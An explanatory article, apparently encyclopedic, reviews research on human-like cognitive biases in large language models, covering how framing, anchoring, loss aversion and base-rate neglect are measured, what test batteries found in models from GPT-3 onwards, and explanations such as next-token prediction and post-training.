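# Human-like cognitive biases in large language models

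## What a cognitive bias is and how it is measured in a language model

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgment or choice from a stated standard of correct reasoning. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced the idea in 1972. Later experiments by them and others showed that people err in the same direction reliably enough to be predictable. Since about 2022, researchers have put similar questions to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the models often make errors similar to people's. The significance of these errors depends on what researchers count as an error and how they measure it.

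### Shortcuts and their errors

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes three heuristics, or mental shortcuts. When people judge whether someone belongs to a group, they go by resemblance to a typical member (representativeness). When they judge how common something is, they go by how easily examples come to mind (availability). When they estimate a number and already have some value at hand, they start from that value and adjust, usually by too little (anchoring).

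Tversky and Kahneman considered these shortcuts economical and usually effective. *Judgment under Uncertainty* begins by comparing the errors they cause to errors in judging distance by eye. People judge distance partly by how sharp an object looks. This usually works, but it leads them to overestimate distances when visibility is poor and underestimate them when the air is very clear. Anyone who knows the visibility can therefore predict the direction of the error.

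To call an answer biased, a researcher needs a rule for what the answer should have been. This rule, called the normative standard, usually comes from logic, probability theory or the requirement that choices be consistent. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's best-known problems, people read a description of Linda, a woman concerned with discrimination and social justice, and say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most pick the feminist bank teller. This violates probability theory because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, so the narrower description cannot be more probable.

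Consistency works a little differently, because it does not single out a correct answer. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, give the example of a model that favours a treatment with a "90% survival rate" over one with a "10% mortality rate". No theorem says how good a treatment has to be before one accepts it. But the two descriptions state the same fact, so a preference between them can only come from the wording. Psychologists call this a framing effect. (Some of them, Gerd Gigerenzer above all, deny that such rules are always the right yardstick for human thinking.)

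In public discussion of AI, "bias" more often means prejudice, such as when a model rates the same job application lower under a woman's name. A cognitive bias need not involve any social group. For example, an irrelevant number can pull a budget estimate upwards. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, but their benchmark of 30 biases includes stereotyping and in-group bias. The in-group test checks whether a model gives a reward to the person who shares a group with it. "Prejudice" was also first on their list of candidates, which they ranked by mentions in writing on management. They dropped it only because they saw no clear way to test it in a model. An average over all 30 biases therefore reflects prejudice to a small extent.

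### Fast and slow thinking

People fall for these problems even when they know the rule they are breaking. A common explanation is the dual-process account. The British psychologists Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans proposed one of the first versions in 1975, and Kahneman later popularized it under the labels System 1 and System 2. System 1 is fast, automatic and associative, while System 2 is slow and deliberate and can follow rules. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. "Ten cents" comes to mind at once as the price of the ball, but a moment's arithmetic shows that the ball must cost five. On this account, biases come from the fast process and affect people's answers when the slow process fails to correct them.

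The theory is about people, but deliberation has an obvious analogue in the many recent language models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, predicts that if this reasoning does for a model what deliberation does for a person, more of it should mean less bias. The analogy may not hold, and several of the experiments on language models in effect test it.

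### How a language model is made

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the developer runs the model over a very large body of text and adjusts its billions of internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The result is a base model, which has been trained only to continue text. Given a question, a base model may produce an answer, or it may produce another forum post asking the same thing, since either could plausibly follow.

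Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It usually starts with instruction tuning, in which the developer trains the model on examples of instructions with good responses. These datasets vary widely. Of the two that Itzhak and his co-authors used, Flan contains more than 1,000 language tasks written as single questions with single answers, while Tulu-2 consists of conversations with an assistant. Many developers then train on human preferences. People compare two responses to the same request and mark the better one, a separate model learns to predict these judgments as a score, and the developer adjusts the language model towards responses that score well. The newest stage is reasoning training, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming, and the developer reinforces the attempts that end in a correct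 answer. A model trained this way, called a reasoning model, writes a long chain of thought before it answers.

A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes while working towards an answer. Before reasoning models existed, users got models to write one by asking for it in the prompt. The reasoning can change the answer because each token the model writes becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next one.

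The sampling temperature, T, also matters for experiments, because it controls how a program picks a token from the model's probabilities. If the model gives token *i* a raw score z_i, the program picks that token with a probability proportional to exp(z_i/T). At T = 1, the program draws from the model's own probabilities. Below 1, it picks the more probable tokens more often. For example, a split of 80% to 20% between two tokens becomes about 94% to 6% at T = 0.5. At T = 0, the program always picks the most probable token.

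Researchers run models at different temperatures, which affects what they can measure. Malberg's team used temperature 0, while Kraishan used 1.0 and asked every question ten times. When the answer is a single token, a model that leans 55 to 45 towards an option gives the same answer at temperature 0 as one that leans 99 to 1. A slight nudge can change the first model's answer, while a much larger nudge can leave the second's unchanged. Repeating the question at a higher temperature lets researchers estimate how strongly a model leans towards an option.

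### Control and treatment prompts

To measure a bias, an experimenter writes two versions of a question that differ only in the feature expected to cause it, which the treatment prompt has and the control prompt lacks. Itzhak and colleagues used an anchoring item in which the model has to allocate a resource. The control prompt is, "Which allocation level do you choose for this purpose?" The treatment prompt adds a question before this one, "Do you intend to allocate more than 74% for this purpose?" The answer options run from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. If 74% is irrelevant to how much the purpose deserves, the model should give the same answer to both versions.

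The item comes from the benchmark of Malberg and colleagues, who built their tests from templates. Each template fixes the wording that matters and leaves gaps for the setting, which GPT-4o, a language model, filled in. One anchoring test concerns a marketing manager at a telecommunications company, and another a quality manager in the semiconductor industry. The team generated five variants for each combination of 200 scenarios and 30 biases, giving 30,000 tests. They read 300 of these and found three with flaws that could upset the logic of the test. They also reversed the order of the answer options in half of the tests, because models tend to favour an option for its position in the list.

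This design is easier to run on language models than on people. A person who sees both versions may realize what is being tested, so psychologists often give each version to a separate group. A model retains nothing between independent calls, so the experimenter can give both versions to the same model and compare the answers.

The control prompt for anchoring is a neutral question, but some biases cannot be tested against one. In the benchmark's framing test, one prompt describes a performance figure favourably and the other describes the same figure unfavourably, so neither is more neutral. In its test of loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, the model chooses between a sure gain and a gamble that might lose money. The two prompts differ only in which option comes first, and the test counts a steady choice of the sure gain as bias, rather than a change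 of answer between prompts.

### The signed bias score

Kraishan, who drew 30 of these items for his own experiment, turns each pair of prompts into a number as follows:

s = k(μT − μC)/(n − 1)

Here μT is the average option number chosen under the treatment prompt, μC is the average under the control prompt, and n is the number of options. The factor k is +1 or −1, set so that the score s is positive when the answers shift in the direction the bias predicts for people. The average can shift by at most n − 1, so s lies between −1 and 1.

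Suppose a model answers the anchoring item ten times in each version, on the scale of 11 options. Its mean choice is option 5.0 without the anchor and option 6.6 with it. People would move up towards 74%, so k is +1, and s = (6.6 − 5.0)/10 = 0.16. Option 1 stands for 0%, so the anchor raises the model's average allocation from 40% to 56%, a shift of 16% of the length of the scale.

Scores from different studies are not always comparable. Kraishan's formula divides the difference between two answers by n − 1, where n is the number of options on the scale, while Malberg's team divide it by the larger answer. On a seven-point scale, Kraishan's formula gives 0.17 both for a move from option 2 to option 3 and for a move from 6 to 7, but Malberg's gives 0.33 for the first and 0.14 for the second. A score of 0.4 in one study and 0.2 in the other may therefore reflect similar behaviour.

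Much of the information in a bias score is in its sign. Malberg's team included a baseline that picks options at random, and its signed scores averaged about zero because moves up and down the scale cancel out. When the team ignored the signs and averaged only the sizes, the random baseline scored 0.54, compared with an average of 0.36 for the 20 language models. By that measure, choosing at random is more biased than GPT-4o. The sign also distinguishes a model that ignores an irrelevant feature from one that reacts to it in the opposite way to people. Neither has the human bias, but only the model that ignores the feature is consistent.

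A model can also score near zero without reasoning well. The smallest model in Malberg's benchmark, a one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, had surprisingly low scores, but it also failed to choose an option in 33% of the tests. A negative score does not always indicate an error. On the loss-aversion items, it means that the model kept choosing the gamble, and Kraishan points out that a decision-maker who maximised expected value would do the same.

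### How many observations, and compared with whom

Researchers can easily ask a model the same question a thousand times and overstate how much evidence they have. Repeated answers to one item share whatever is peculiar to that item, such as its industry, wording and sums of money. Collecting more of them gives a more precise estimate of how the model responds to that item, but doesn't show how it would respond to a different one. For a claim about anchoring in general, the independent observations are therefore the items rather than individual answers.

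Kraishan's loss-aversion result shows why the number of test items matters. He gave five items for each bias to seven models at several settings, which produced 85 scores per bias from about 1,700 answers. The mean score for loss aversion was −0.586, the furthest from zero in the study, and all seven models showed an effect in the same direction. Treating the 85 scores as independent would have made the result look overwhelming. Kraishan instead averaged the scores for each item, which left five means and four degrees of freedom, and got a t-value of −1.91. With so few items, a t-value has to reach about 2.78 in either direction to pass the usual 5% test, and the items disagreed too much for that. The effect may well be real, but five items cannot establish it.

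Kraishan tested no people, so the scores alone don't show how human-like a model's biases are. The human direction, k, came with the benchmark. Malberg's team had designed its tests from published psychology research and compared models with random choice, not with human participants. A positive score therefore means that a model moved in the direction the literature reports for people, on scenarios that GPT-4o helped write and that people might answer differently. The model that scored 0.16 would be much less susceptible than people if they scored 0.40 on the same item, but if they scored 0.02, it would have a weakness that people barely share. Researchers would need to give people the same questions to find out which is the case.

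*Anchors in the Machine* (2025) cites work by Suri and colleagues that compared anchoring in ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with anchoring in human participants. It also cautions that similar behaviour is not evidence of the same underlying process. A person may anchor because they start from the number in front of them and stop adjusting too soon, while a model might give the same answer only because numbers that appear near each other in its training text tend to be similar in size.

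## What the test batteries have found on framing, risk and probability

Much of the early work used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model released before ChatGPT. GPT-3 is now far behind the best models, but later studies reused many of the same test problems, and the answers were similarly hard to interpret.

### GPT-3 as an experimental subject

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2023) treated the model like a participant in a psychology experiment. They started with twelve vignettes, which are short invented situations followed by a question. GPT-3 answered six correctly and made a common human mistake on each of the other six.

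GPT-3 also got some problems right that most people get wrong. In the cab problem, 85% of a city's cabs are green and 15% are blue. In the classic version, a witness who is right 80% of the time says that the cab in an accident was blue. People tend to put the probability that it was blue at about 80%, which ignores how rare blue cabs are (base-rate neglect). Bayes' rule combines the witness's accuracy with the share of blue cabs and gives (0.15 × 0.8)/(0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2), or about 41%. GPT-3's answer was approximately correct.

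GPT-3 also did well on Wason's card task. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the participant has to choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people turn over A and 4. GPT-3 chose A and 7, which is correct because only an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 could break the rule.

On other vignettes, GPT-3 made the same mistakes as people, giving the intuitive wrong answers to the Linda problem and the bat-and-ball question. In an earlier version of the paper, Binz and Schulz (2022) also describe a problem about a large and a small hospital. The question is which hospital has more days on which over 60% of the babies born are boys. The answer is the small one, because small samples vary more. GPT-3 answered, as most people do, that the two would have about the same number of such days.

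When Binz and Schulz slightly changed the vignettes, GPT-3 gave much stranger answers. All the cabs in the cab problem are green or blue, but GPT-3 put the probability that the cab was black at 20%. When Wason's cards were listed as 4, 7, A and K, it wrongly chose A and K. It still priced the ball at ten cents when told, nonsensically, that the bat cost a dollar more "than the bat".

These failures cast doubt on the original twelve answers. The vignettes are famous, so GPT-3's training text probably included them or something similar, and a model can repeat a well-known answer, right or wrong, without working through the problem.

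Binz and Schulz therefore also used computer-generated problems. In the largest set, GPT-3 chose between two gambles in each of more than 13,000 problems. Binz and Schulz scored each choice by its regret, which is the expected payoff of the better gamble minus that of the chosen one. The largest version of GPT-3 did better than chance but worse than people, while the three smaller versions did no better than chance. When Binz and Schulz varied the wording, currency and option labels on 2,500 of the gambles, ten of the twelve variations gave the same result, so this finding held up much better than the results from the vignettes.

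They then looked for six biases that Kahneman and Tversky had reported in 1979 along with prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk. Each bias appears as a difference between the answers to two matched problems. If a model picks an option with probability p₁ in one problem and p₂ in the other, the log-odds ratio is:

ln[p₁/(1 − p₁)] − ln[p₂/(1 − p₂)]

Binz and Schulz set up each comparison so that a positive value meant a difference in the same direction as in humans. The value is zero when the two probabilities are equal.

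GPT-3 showed three of the six biases. Its choices changed when the same problem was described in terms of losses instead of gains. It preferred a guaranteed outcome to a risky one that was worth slightly more on average. And it gave more weight to the difference between a 1% and a 2% chance than to the difference between 41% and 42%.

It did not show the reflection effect, in which people avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose. (The paper reverses this definition.) It also did not show the human tendencies to let the order of the stages in a gamble affect the choice and to treat the step from $10 to $20 as bigger than the step from $110 to $120.

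Binz and Schulz also gave GPT-3 a bandit task, in which a player repeatedly picks one of two slot machines and learns about their payoffs only by playing. GPT-3 played slightly better than people overall, with an average regret of 2.72 against 3.24. But unlike people, GPT-3 did not try the less familiar machine more often when it had many rounds left to use what it learned.

When the slot machines became investment funds, with the original option labels, GPT-3 began to favour the option it had seen more often. Only the story had changed, so judged by consistency, this looks like a framing effect. Binz and Schulz suggest more charitably that caution may be sensible because financial decisions usually have high stakes.

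*Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) adapted several classic laboratory experiments to text, including some on effects that are not errors of judgment. One was the distance effect, in which people compare two numbers faster when the numbers are further apart. Another was the SNARC effect, in which people respond faster to small numbers on their left and to large numbers on their right. GPT-3 showed counterparts of both, but no anchoring. Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, found some anchoring in GPT-3, so results depended on the test even for a single model.

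### The disease problem

Jones and Steinhardt's main experiment on GPT-3 was a version of the best-known test of framing, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981. A deadly disease affects 600 people, and the participant has to choose between two options:

- Option A saves exactly 200 people.
- Option B has a 1/3 probability of saving all 600 and a 2/3 probability of saving nobody.

A second version describes the same options in terms of deaths. Under option A, exactly 400 people die. Under option B, there is a 1/3 probability that nobody dies and a 2/3 probability that all 600 die.

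Both options save 200 people on average (600 × 1/3 = 200), and the two versions differ only in wording. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, 28% of people chose the gamble under the "save" wording and 78% chose it under the "die" wording.

Jones and Steinhardt varied the problem more than the original study had, using eight population sizes, from 60 to 6,000, and eleven probabilities of saving everyone, from 1/6 to 5/6. They raised the number of people option A saved as the probability rose, so both options always saved the same number on average. They also swapped the options' labels and order to make four variants of each problem, for a total of 8 × 11 × 4 = 352 prompts per wording. The table below shows how often GPT-3 and people chose the gamble.

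| Probability that the gamble saves everyone | "Save" wording | "Die" wording | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, below 1/2 | 11.3% | 60.0% | 48.7 |
| GPT-3, exactly 1/2 | 21.9% | 46.9% | 25.0 |
| GPT-3, above 1/2 | 84.4% | 93.8% | 9.4 |
| GPT-3, all probabilities | 45.4% | 74.1% | 28.7 |
| People, 1/3 | 28% | 78% | 50 |

GPT-3's overall figures of 45.4% and 74.1% combine eleven probabilities, while the people in the original study saw only one. At the probabilities below 1/2, which make a fairer comparison, GPT-3 took the gamble less often than people did under both wordings, but the change in wording shifted its choices almost exactly as much as theirs.

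When the gamble's chance of saving everyone was above 1/2, GPT-3 nearly always took it, so the wording could make little difference. Jones and Steinhardt suggest that people might do the same, because a gamble that will probably save everyone feels less risky, but they did not test this on people.

Another possible explanation for the "save" figures is that GPT-3 simply chose the gamble whenever it was more likely to succeed than fail, without considering how many people the certain option would save. This can't explain the "die" figures, because GPT-3 then chose the gamble 60% of the time even when it would probably fail.

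GPT-3 therefore showed a strong human-like framing effect when the problem used a probability of 1/3 but very little when it used 4/5, so a study's findings could depend heavily on which probability it tested. Some models from 2025 show the effect in reverse.

### The same approach applied to code

Most of Jones and Steinhardt's experiments tested Codex, a relative of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to write programs. A program either passes its tests or fails them, so there is less room to argue about what counts as a correct answer.

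In the framing test, an irrelevant, unfinished function appeared before each of 164 programming problems. Codex solved 32.9% of the problems without the extra function and between 2.4% and 10.6% with it, depending on which line the function contained. On average, it copied that line into its answer 81% of the time. This is only loosely related to framing in people, because the two versions of the disease problem contain the same facts, whereas Codex received extra text and copied it.

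Another test drew on attribute substitution, the human habit of answering an easier question in place of a hard one. Jones and Steinhardt asked Codex to write functions with misleading names, such as one called "product_plus_2" that should return a sum. Codex's accuracy fell from 100% to less than 5%, and in most cases it wrote the function the name described.

The same tendency could do damage. Codex was asked for code to delete only the files that used all of the software packages listed in the prompt. When the prompt listed three or more packages, the code deleted the wrong files at least 80% of the time. With one or two packages, it was right 90% of the time.

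### Batteries of many biases

Later studies tested many biases on many models. Malberg and colleagues, whose 30,000 tests the previous section described, found each of the 30 biases they tested in at least some of their 20 models. This is a weak standard, since a bias counts even if most of the models lack it. Itzhak and colleagues also explain that the 30 were selected from a chart of 188 known biases.

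*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper et al., 2025) tested fewer biases on more models. It collected 2.8 million responses from 45 models to 220 scenarios covering eight biases. The models' answers were consistent with the bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases.

That is about 280 responses per model for each scenario, but there are fewer than 30 scenarios per bias on average, and the scenarios are the independent observations. The percentages also need a baseline, because a model choosing at random would give the biased answer half the time on a question with two options and a tenth of the time on a question with ten.

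### Preferences and beliefs

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) separated questions about preferences from questions about beliefs, which other batteries had mixed together. Preference questions ask which option a model would choose. The standard for most of them is expected utility theory, in which an agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and chooses the option with the highest total. Belief questions ask what is true or how likely something is, and the standard for most of them is probability theory.

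The team took six questions about preferences and ten about beliefs from the psychology literature. It asked twelve models each question 100 times. The models came from four families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. Each family included a large model, a smaller one of the same generation and an older one. The team then classified each answer as rational, human-like (the mistake most people make) or other.

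One preference question, for example, has two scenarios. In the first, the model receives $1,000 and chooses between a further $500 for certain and a 50% chance of a further $1,000. In the second, it receives $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. In both, the certain option leaves it with $1,500, and the gamble leaves it with either $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain option in the first scenario and the gamble in the second.

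On this question, Bini and colleagues counted an answer as rational only if the model took the certain option both times, so the model had to be both consistent and averse to risk. Gambling both times is just as consistent, but they classed it as "other."

GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the human-like answer to this question in all 100 runs, while Llama 3 70B gave the rational answer in all 100. All four large models showed ambiguity aversion, the preference for a bet with known odds over one with unknown odds, in every run. Gemini gave mostly human-like answers on five of the six preference questions, Claude on four, and GPT-4 and Llama on three each.

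The models differed on loss aversion. GPT-4 and Llama never gave the human-like answer, while Claude gave it 66% of the time and Gemini 88%. In Kraishan's experiment, which used different test items and models, the average effect was in the opposite direction to the human bias. Loss aversion in language models seems to depend on the model and the question.

The large models did much better on beliefs. Gemini gave mostly rational answers to all ten questions, GPT-4 and Claude to eight, and Llama to five. In every run, all four correctly answered the conjunction problem and a question about the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a streak of one outcome makes the other more likely. They also mostly solved the hospital problem, which GPT-3 had failed.

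The team compared the large models with their predecessors to see how answers changed with generation, and then with their smaller versions to see how answers changed with size. The figures below are differences in percentage points, adjusted for model family.

| Comparison | Preferences: rational | Preferences: human-like | Beliefs: rational | Beliefs: human-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer instead of older | −23.1 | +27.3 | +40.9 | −33.3 |
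| Larger instead of smaller | −33.1 | +21.6 | +23.9 | −15.7 |

Newer and larger models were more rational about beliefs and less rational about preferences. All the differences were statistically significant except the 21.6-point rise in human-like preferences from smaller to larger models.

The comparison by size is weaker than the one by generation. Bini and colleagues treated GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4, but OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4o's size, and GPT-4o came out a year later and scored higher on a standard test of knowledge. Most of the other sizes are unofficial estimates. Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B are the best pair for comparing sizes because they have similar designs and training data.

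All twelve models date from 2022 to 2024, so the trend may not hold for current ones. The questions are also well known, as Binz and Schulz's vignettes were, so a newer model may do better on the hospital problem partly because its training data contains more explanations of it.

Two further experiments avoid this last problem, because the models had to respond to charts instead of textbook questions. Only six of the twelve models took part, a large and a small one from each family except Llama. In the first experiment, they forecast a series in which each value depends on the one before:

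x_t = μ + ρx_{t−1} + ε_t

Here μ is a constant, ε_t is random noise, and ρ sets how much of one value carries over to the next. If ρ is 0, the latest value doesn't help predict the next one, so a good forecaster ignores it. People tend to forecast as if ρ were higher than it is, especially when the true ρ is low.

Bini and colleagues generated 600 series and estimated the ρ that each model's forecasts implied. The small models overestimated it, as people do. The large models came close to the true value when forecasting one step ahead but overestimated it when forecasting five steps ahead. A more detailed description of the process made the large models' one-step forecasts worse, whereas people in the original study had not reacted to it.

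The second experiment tested preferences. The models saw price charts of 1,000 stocks and decided how much of a fixed sum to invest in each. People invest more when the eye-catching parts of a chart show high returns. Bini and colleagues report that the large models behaved more like people in this respect than the small ones did.

Their coefficients support a weaker claim. On their main measure, the small GPT and Gemini models invested less when the eye-catching returns were high, the reverse of what people do. The large models in these two families had coefficients closer to zero, but only Claude 3 Opus had one clearly in the human direction.

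### Why averages over many biases mislead

A single bias score for a model would hide most of this. For example, larger models gave an estimated 21.6 points more human-like answers than smaller ones on six of Bini's questions, but 15.7 points fewer on the other ten. Averaged over all sixteen questions, the change is about (6 × 21.6 − 10 × 15.7)/16 = −1.7 points, which would suggest that larger models are about as biased as smaller ones.

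The average also depends on the mix of questions. The battery has six questions about preferences and ten about beliefs, and newer models score about 11 points less human-like on it than older ones. If it had ten about preferences and six about beliefs, with the same average change for each kind, newer models would score about 5 points more human-like. Two batteries can therefore give opposite results on whether newer models are less biased, just because they test different biases.

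The pattern in answers to Bini's questions also appears in *MindScope* (2024), a battery run on twelve models. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 showed less of most, but not all, biases than the 7-billion-parameter version. GPT-4 showed the fewest biases of the twelve models, but it also evaluated the answers, so this result deserves some caution.

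## Five explanations of biased answers in language models

Language models often make the same errors as people, but which errors they make depends on the model, the wording and the kind of question. Researchers have proposed five explanations. Models may learn the biases from human text, or post-training may create or enlarge them. The biases may be artifacts of the tests. They may be weaknesses that disappear as models become more capable. Finally, many of the answers may be reasonable given limited information or computation, in which case it is wrong to call them biased.

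### Models learn the biases from human text

People wrote most of the text that models learn from, and people have biases. Suppose writers tend to approve of a treatment when they describe it by its survival rate and to worry when they describe it by its mortality rate. A model that has learned to continue such text will respond more favorably to the survival rate, because approval is more likely to follow that description than worry is.

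In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) made a broader argument based on the task that shaped the model. A biologist might similarly explain the human taste for sugar and fat, which helped our ancestors when such food was scarce but harms people who can have it whenever they like. Language models developed to predict the next word (autoregression), and people now use them for tasks such as arithmetic and sorting. McCoy and colleagues predicted that a model would do worse at these tasks when the correct answer was improbable text, even if a simple rule fully determined the answer.

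Their reasoning uses Bayes' rule. A model looks for the output that is most probable given its input, and

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

Here P(input | output) measures how well a candidate answer fits the input, and P(output) measures how probable the answer is as text, regardless of the input. If a rule allows only one answer, P(input | output) is zero for every other candidate, so P(output) makes no difference. But a neural network rarely learns a rule perfectly. It assigns some probability to wrong candidates, and it may output one of them if that candidate is much more probable as text than the correct answer.

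Rot-13 is a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on in the alphabet, so "owl" becomes "bjy" and "own" becomes "bja". Suppose a model is decoding a message that ends "building a bridge of their owl". Based on the letters alone, it rates "owl" as 100 times more likely than "own". Based on the rest of the sentence alone, it rates "own" as 1,000 times more likely than "owl". The combined odds favour "own" by 10 to 1, so the model wrongly answers "own". McCoy and colleagues claim only that a system trained to predict text should behave roughly as though it calculated these two factors, not that models actually do so.

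They tested the prediction by asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decode rot-13 messages at temperature 0. The answers came from three sets of sentences:

- The high-probability set had 100 sentences from an online news service, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?"
- The medium-probability set replaced some of the words with unlikely but grammatical words of the same length, as in "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"
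- The low-probability set shuffled the words of the medium set, apart from the first and last, as in "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

The same letter-by-letter shift decodes all the coded messages, so someone who can decode one should be able to decode the rest. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the high-probability sentences correctly but only 13% of the low-probability ones. GPT-3.5 also did worse on low-probability sentences, and the effect was statistically significant for both models. The coded messages themselves were about equally improbable in all three sets, so the difference in accuracy came from how probable the answers were. Poor spelling doesn't explain the difference, since both models could spell almost all of 1,000 test words.

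The theory also predicts which wrong answers a model will give. To test this, the team changed one word in each news sentence to a similar but unlikely word. In one sentence, people's names were "chanted" instead of "changed" for security reasons. Both models wrote the more probable word more often than the correct one. When GPT-4 decoded a much rarer cipher, with a shift of ten places, its answers often had little to do with the message. Some were famous quotations, including the opening of "To be or not to be". This fits the Bayesian argument, because a model that can barely decode the input must rely mostly on how probable the output is.

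How common a task is also affects accuracy. GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order, but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, a task estimated to be about 150 times rarer in web text. With numbers, it scored 82% for ascending order and 80% for descending order, which are about equally common.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) extended the tests to Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, and again found that probability affected accuracy. They suggest that pretraining shapes a model more than instruction tuning does, because pretraining makes up most of the training, but they left instruction tuning to future work.

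In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) removed the evidence from the cipher task by giving three small models strings of random letters and asking which shift had produced them. Every shift was equally plausible, but each model favoured certain shifts, which differed between models.

People make few of these errors. Someone who can apply a cipher does not usually fail because the message contains a particular word, such as "owl", and McCoy and colleagues conclude that researchers should not evaluate models as if they were people. Their argument explains a human-like bias only if the more probable text already reflects that bias.

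### Probable text and reasoning models

Training a model to reason rewards correct answers instead of probable text, so it might remove the effect. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested a preview version of OpenAI's o1, one of the first reasoning models. o1 did much better than earlier models on many of the tasks, but its accuracy on the cipher still fell from 92% for the most probable sentences to 47% for the least probable.

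The effect of task frequency mostly disappeared, partly because o1 got nearly everything right. When the team made sorting harder by using only words that began with "i", o1 again did better at alphabetical order than at the reverse. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9% accuracy, but it used far more tokens on the second letters. A rare task can therefore remain harder for a model even when the model is about as accurate on it as on a common one.

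McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways reasoning could preserve the effect. The chain of thought is also generated text, so the model may drift towards probable wording as it produces it. If o1 compares several lines of reasoning, it may tend to select one that leads to a more probable answer.

Newer models make related mistakes. *BrainBench* (2026) includes questions about taking a car to a nearby car wash. Walking usually makes sense for short trips, but here the car has to get there too. Models averaged 40% on questions with such unstated physical constraints. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gave nine recent models riddle-like questions that contained no trick. The models looked for one anyway in 49.7% of trials, compared with 82.7% for real riddles. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually adapted, so the habit is not inevitable.

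Reasoning can even make such a mistake more likely. In a puzzle from *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025), a pair of rabbits is permanently infertile. A model without reasoning training correctly answered that the population would stay the same. A reasoning model rejected that reading as trivial, treated the infertility as temporary, and gave the Fibonacci growth that answers the familiar version of the puzzle.

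### Children's errors in arithmetic

Opedal, Stolfo and colleagues (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving*, looked for a more specifically human pattern. They asked whether models have trouble with the same arithmetic word problems as children. They divided the solution into three steps and tested a known difficulty at each:

- Understanding the text: children do better with "Bob has 3 fewer apples than Alice" than with "Alice has 3 more apples than Bob". Both require subtraction to find Bob's total, but "more" suggests addition.
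- Planning the solution: children do better when Alice gives Bob 3 apples than when the problem compares how many each of them has, even if the calculation is the same.
- Doing the arithmetic: children do better when they don't have to carry or borrow a digit, so 25 − 3 is easier than 22 − 3.

For each test, the team generated 500 new pairs of problems that the models were unlikely to have seen in training. The team ran the tests on twelve models, ranging from small versions of Llama 2 to GPT-4 Turbo. Most answered both directly and with a chain of thought, which gave 23 comparisons per test.

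The models resembled children at the first two steps. The misleading wording lowered accuracy in all 23 cases, significantly in 20, and comparison problems were significantly harder than transfer problems in 21. The models did not resemble children at the arithmetic step, where only one of 23 results was significant.

That last finding is less clear than the count suggests, because several models solved over 95% of these problems with or without carrying, which left little room for a difference. The four smallest Llama models did 5 to 7 points worse on problems that required carrying when they answered directly. But with a chain of thought, two of the four did about 5 points better on those problems, so the effect was not consistent.

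A chain of thought usually increased the effect of misleading wording. For example, when the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 answered directly, it scored 16.4% on the straightforward wording and 11.8% on the misleading wording. With a chain of thought, it scored 67.0% and 28.6%. Both scores improved, but the gap between them grew from 4.6 to 38.4 percentage points.

Opedal and colleagues think the training text is the most plausible cause. Adults also find the straightforward wording easier, so people who write word problems may use it more often. The team could not inspect the models' training data, so they looked at three public collections of word problems that the models had probably seen. They found 18 comparison problems, 15 with the straightforward wording and 3 with the misleading wording, and an estimated 260 transfer problems. The ratios fit the explanation, but 18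 problems are not much evidence about what a model saw in training.

The absence of a carrying effect also fits, though less closely. Children find carrying hard partly because they have to hold a digit in working memory, and a model may not have the same limitation. Opedal's team also considered whether models and people process the text in similar ways, but thought this less likely.

Models have since become much better at these problems. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025) calls them excellent solvers, but argues that they have perfected the student practice of solving word problems without making sense of them.

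### Post-training creates or enlarges the biases

People supply many of the example responses used in post-training and many of the judgments of which answer is better. If they share the usual human intuitions, they will tend to prefer answers that fit those intuitions, and the training will reinforce those answers. Itzhak, Stanovsky and Belinkov argued in earlier work with Nir Rosenfeld that instruction tuning and training on human preferences can produce biases in this way.

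Post-training might also strengthen a tendency the base model already has. Some developers use reinforcement learning to reward a model for reasoning its way to the next word in an existing text. *BOW* (2025) gives an example in which "Mary is a" is followed by "nurse", a word to which the base model already assigns a higher probability than "doctor". The model then learns to produce reasoning that supports "nurse", even though the context allowed other words.

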